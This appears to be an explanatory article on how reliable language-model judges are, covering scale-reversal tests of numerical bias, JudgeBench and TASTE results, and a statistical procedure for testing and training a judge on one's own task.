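A judge that scores answers against a rubric may follow the descriptions, or it may tend to give certain numbers whatever they mean, such as a 4 for most decent answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, distinguished these possibilities by reversing the scale. Seven judges scored answers first with the usual rubric, in which 5 means excellent, and then with one in which 1 means excellent. Subtracting the second score from 6 converts it to the usual scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, an excellent answer gets 5 and then 1, which converts to 5 and matches the first score. If the judge gives 4 both times regardless of the descriptions, the second score converts to 2 and doesn't match.

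Judges also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the usual rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the usual and reversed runs

On a set of 1,600 summaries, Gemma 4 31B reproduced 97.7% of its scores when the rubric stayed the same and 80.8% after the reversal, a deficit of about 17 points. GPT-5.4 reproduced 86.2% and 81.9%, a deficit of about 4 points. The two models look about equally good if only the rates after the reversal are compared. Across five benchmarks, 30 of the 35 deficits were larger than 2 points.

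All seven judges had been through post-training, so learning to follow instructions hasn't fully removed these habits. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show where the habits began. A habit of giving good answers high numbers does little harm on the usual scale, but a large deficit means the scores depend partly on something other than the rubric. On the summaries, most judges had the smallest deficits when checking facts against the source text and the largest when rating coherence or relevance, where they had to supply more of the standard themselves.

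Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the usual score and the converted one. If a judge gave every answer a 4, each average would be 3, so the habit would no longer favour any answer. On three benchmarks of answer pairs, averaging raised accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, but never by more than 3.3 points. Averages also tie less often than whole numbers, which may explain part of the gain.

### Tests on hard material

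*JudgeBench* tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer that is hard to check, which none of the tests above does. It uses 350 pairs of answers, one objectively right and the other wrong, to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. The two answers in a pair therefore have the same style, and the mistakes are subtle.

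In 2024, *JudgeBench* reported that GPT-4o and many other strong models were only slightly better than random guessing at judging answers. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because it was judging its own answers to questions it couldn't answer reliably.

Newer models do much better. In the scale-reversal study, which used 620 JudgeBench pairs, Qwen3.5-27B picked the correct answer in 87.9% of pairs, rising to 89.9% with averaged scores. Gemma 4 31B reached 84.4% the same way. GPT-5-mini scored 100%, but on a smaller sample, because only the open models judged the full set. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, when judges saw both answers together and a verdict that changed when the answers were swapped counted as an error. Current models can also solve many of these questions, and a judge that can do so only has to check which answer matches its solution. A high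 JudgeBench score is therefore good evidence that a judge is reliable on questions with one correct answer, but little evidence that it is reliable on essays or advice.

Nobody can look up the right verdict on a research proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals.

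Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%. Models that do very well on questions like JudgeBench's can therefore still be poor judges of research.

The human labels also needed a lot of work. Before the discussions, researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on only 53% of comparisons, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% when one researcher was strongly confident but 49% across all confidence levels, so discussion alone didn't raise it. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and on most of the original comparisons the researchers shared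 no standard that a model could learn.

A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor Fable had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals. The reader also pointed out that Fable used little reasoning and had no web search. More reasoning does seem to help Fable, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. Of five models, only Fable improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them individually.

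Better instructions also helped some models. Fable scored 46% with no guidance and 60% with the rubric the researchers had used. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Judging by the models' explanations, one reason may be that they often looked up which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of assessing the proposal. With only 92 pairs, though, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

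### Testing a judge on one's own task

Public benchmarks can rule out weak judges, but a user still has to test the remaining ones on the material they will actually judge. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect 500 pairs of answers from real use, each to a different question. Have the people whose standard matters choose the better answer, and have a second person label at least 100 of the pairs independently. If the judge will compare answers from a single model, as it often does in reinforcement learning, use pairs of that kind.
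2. Use 100 pairs to choose a prompt. Try a plain request, a rubric and a few worked examples, each with and without reasoning. Take the worked examples from outside the 500 pairs.
3. Run the chosen prompt on the other 400 pairs in both orders. If the judge gives scores, reverse the scale as well. Record how often the verdicts conflict, then average them.
4. Run a judge from a different model family on the same 400 pairs, along with a trivial rule such as picking the longer answer.
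5. If thousands of further labels are available, train a judge on them and test it on the same 400 pairs, next to the model it started from.

The second judge in step 4 is mainly useful for finding doubtful cases. The pairs on which the two judges disagree are the best ones to send to a person. Combining the judges' verdicts helps less, partly because models share many errors. In SAGE, panels of three models contradicted themselves only 2% to 13% less often than their best member.

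The number of pairs determines how small a difference the test can detect. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a judge scores 75%, the margin of error is 8.5 points with 100 pairs and 4.2 points with 400. With 100 pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 66% to 84%, so 100 pairs are enough to reject a prompt that fails badly but not to choose between two good ones. Fable's 60% on TASTE has a margin of 10 points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and aren't independent.

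When two judges see the same pairs, any difference in their accuracy comes from the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, only judge A is right on 40 and only judge B is right on 20. A is ahead by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the lead is probably real. With 100 pairs and counts of 10 and 5, the lead is the same but the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so it could easily be luck.

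Labels from two people on the same pairs show what score to aim for. If the two agree on 80% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, each follows their common standard about 89% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80). A perfect judge would then match one person's labels on only about 89% of pairs, so a prompted judge that scores 85% could improve by only about four percentage points.

### When to change the prompt and when to train

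The pattern of results usually suggests what to do next.

| Result | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many verdicts are missing or unusable | The model doesn't follow the format | Add an example, or read the verdict from the probabilities |
| Verdicts often change with the order or scale | Close cases, or habits about positions and numbers | Average both versions |
| A rubric or a few examples bring accuracy close to the human limit | The model needed only to know the standard | Keep the prompt |
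| A larger model does much better with the same prompt | The smaller model lacks knowledge or skill | Use the larger model, or train the smaller one |
| All prompted models fall short, but people agree with each other | The standard is hard to put into words, or the task is too hard | Train on many labels |
| People disagree with each other | There is no common standard | Agree on one before collecting more labels |

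For the fifth result, a user can check whether training is likely to help by training one judge on half of the labels and another on all of them. If the second is clearly better on the test pairs, more labels should help. If the two do equally well and both still fall short, the model probably can't do the task, and more labels of the same kind won't help. Training can require many labels, such as the 30,000 in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments.

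Training on judging data doesn't always produce a better judge. On Liu and colleagues' four datasets, the trained judge OffsetBias scored 80.7%, compared with 62.1% for its starting model, Llama 3 8B. Prometheus 2 scored 65.2%, 5 points below its starting model with a plain prompt. It beat that model on the two easier datasets but did much worse on the one with deliberately misleading answers. A user who had tested both models only on the easier datasets would have chosen Prometheus 2, the worse judge overall.

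The test also needs repeating when the judge or the models it judges change. The new sample should include new questions as well as new answers, because the judges Singh and colleagues trained lost more accuracy on unfamiliar questions than on answers from newer models.
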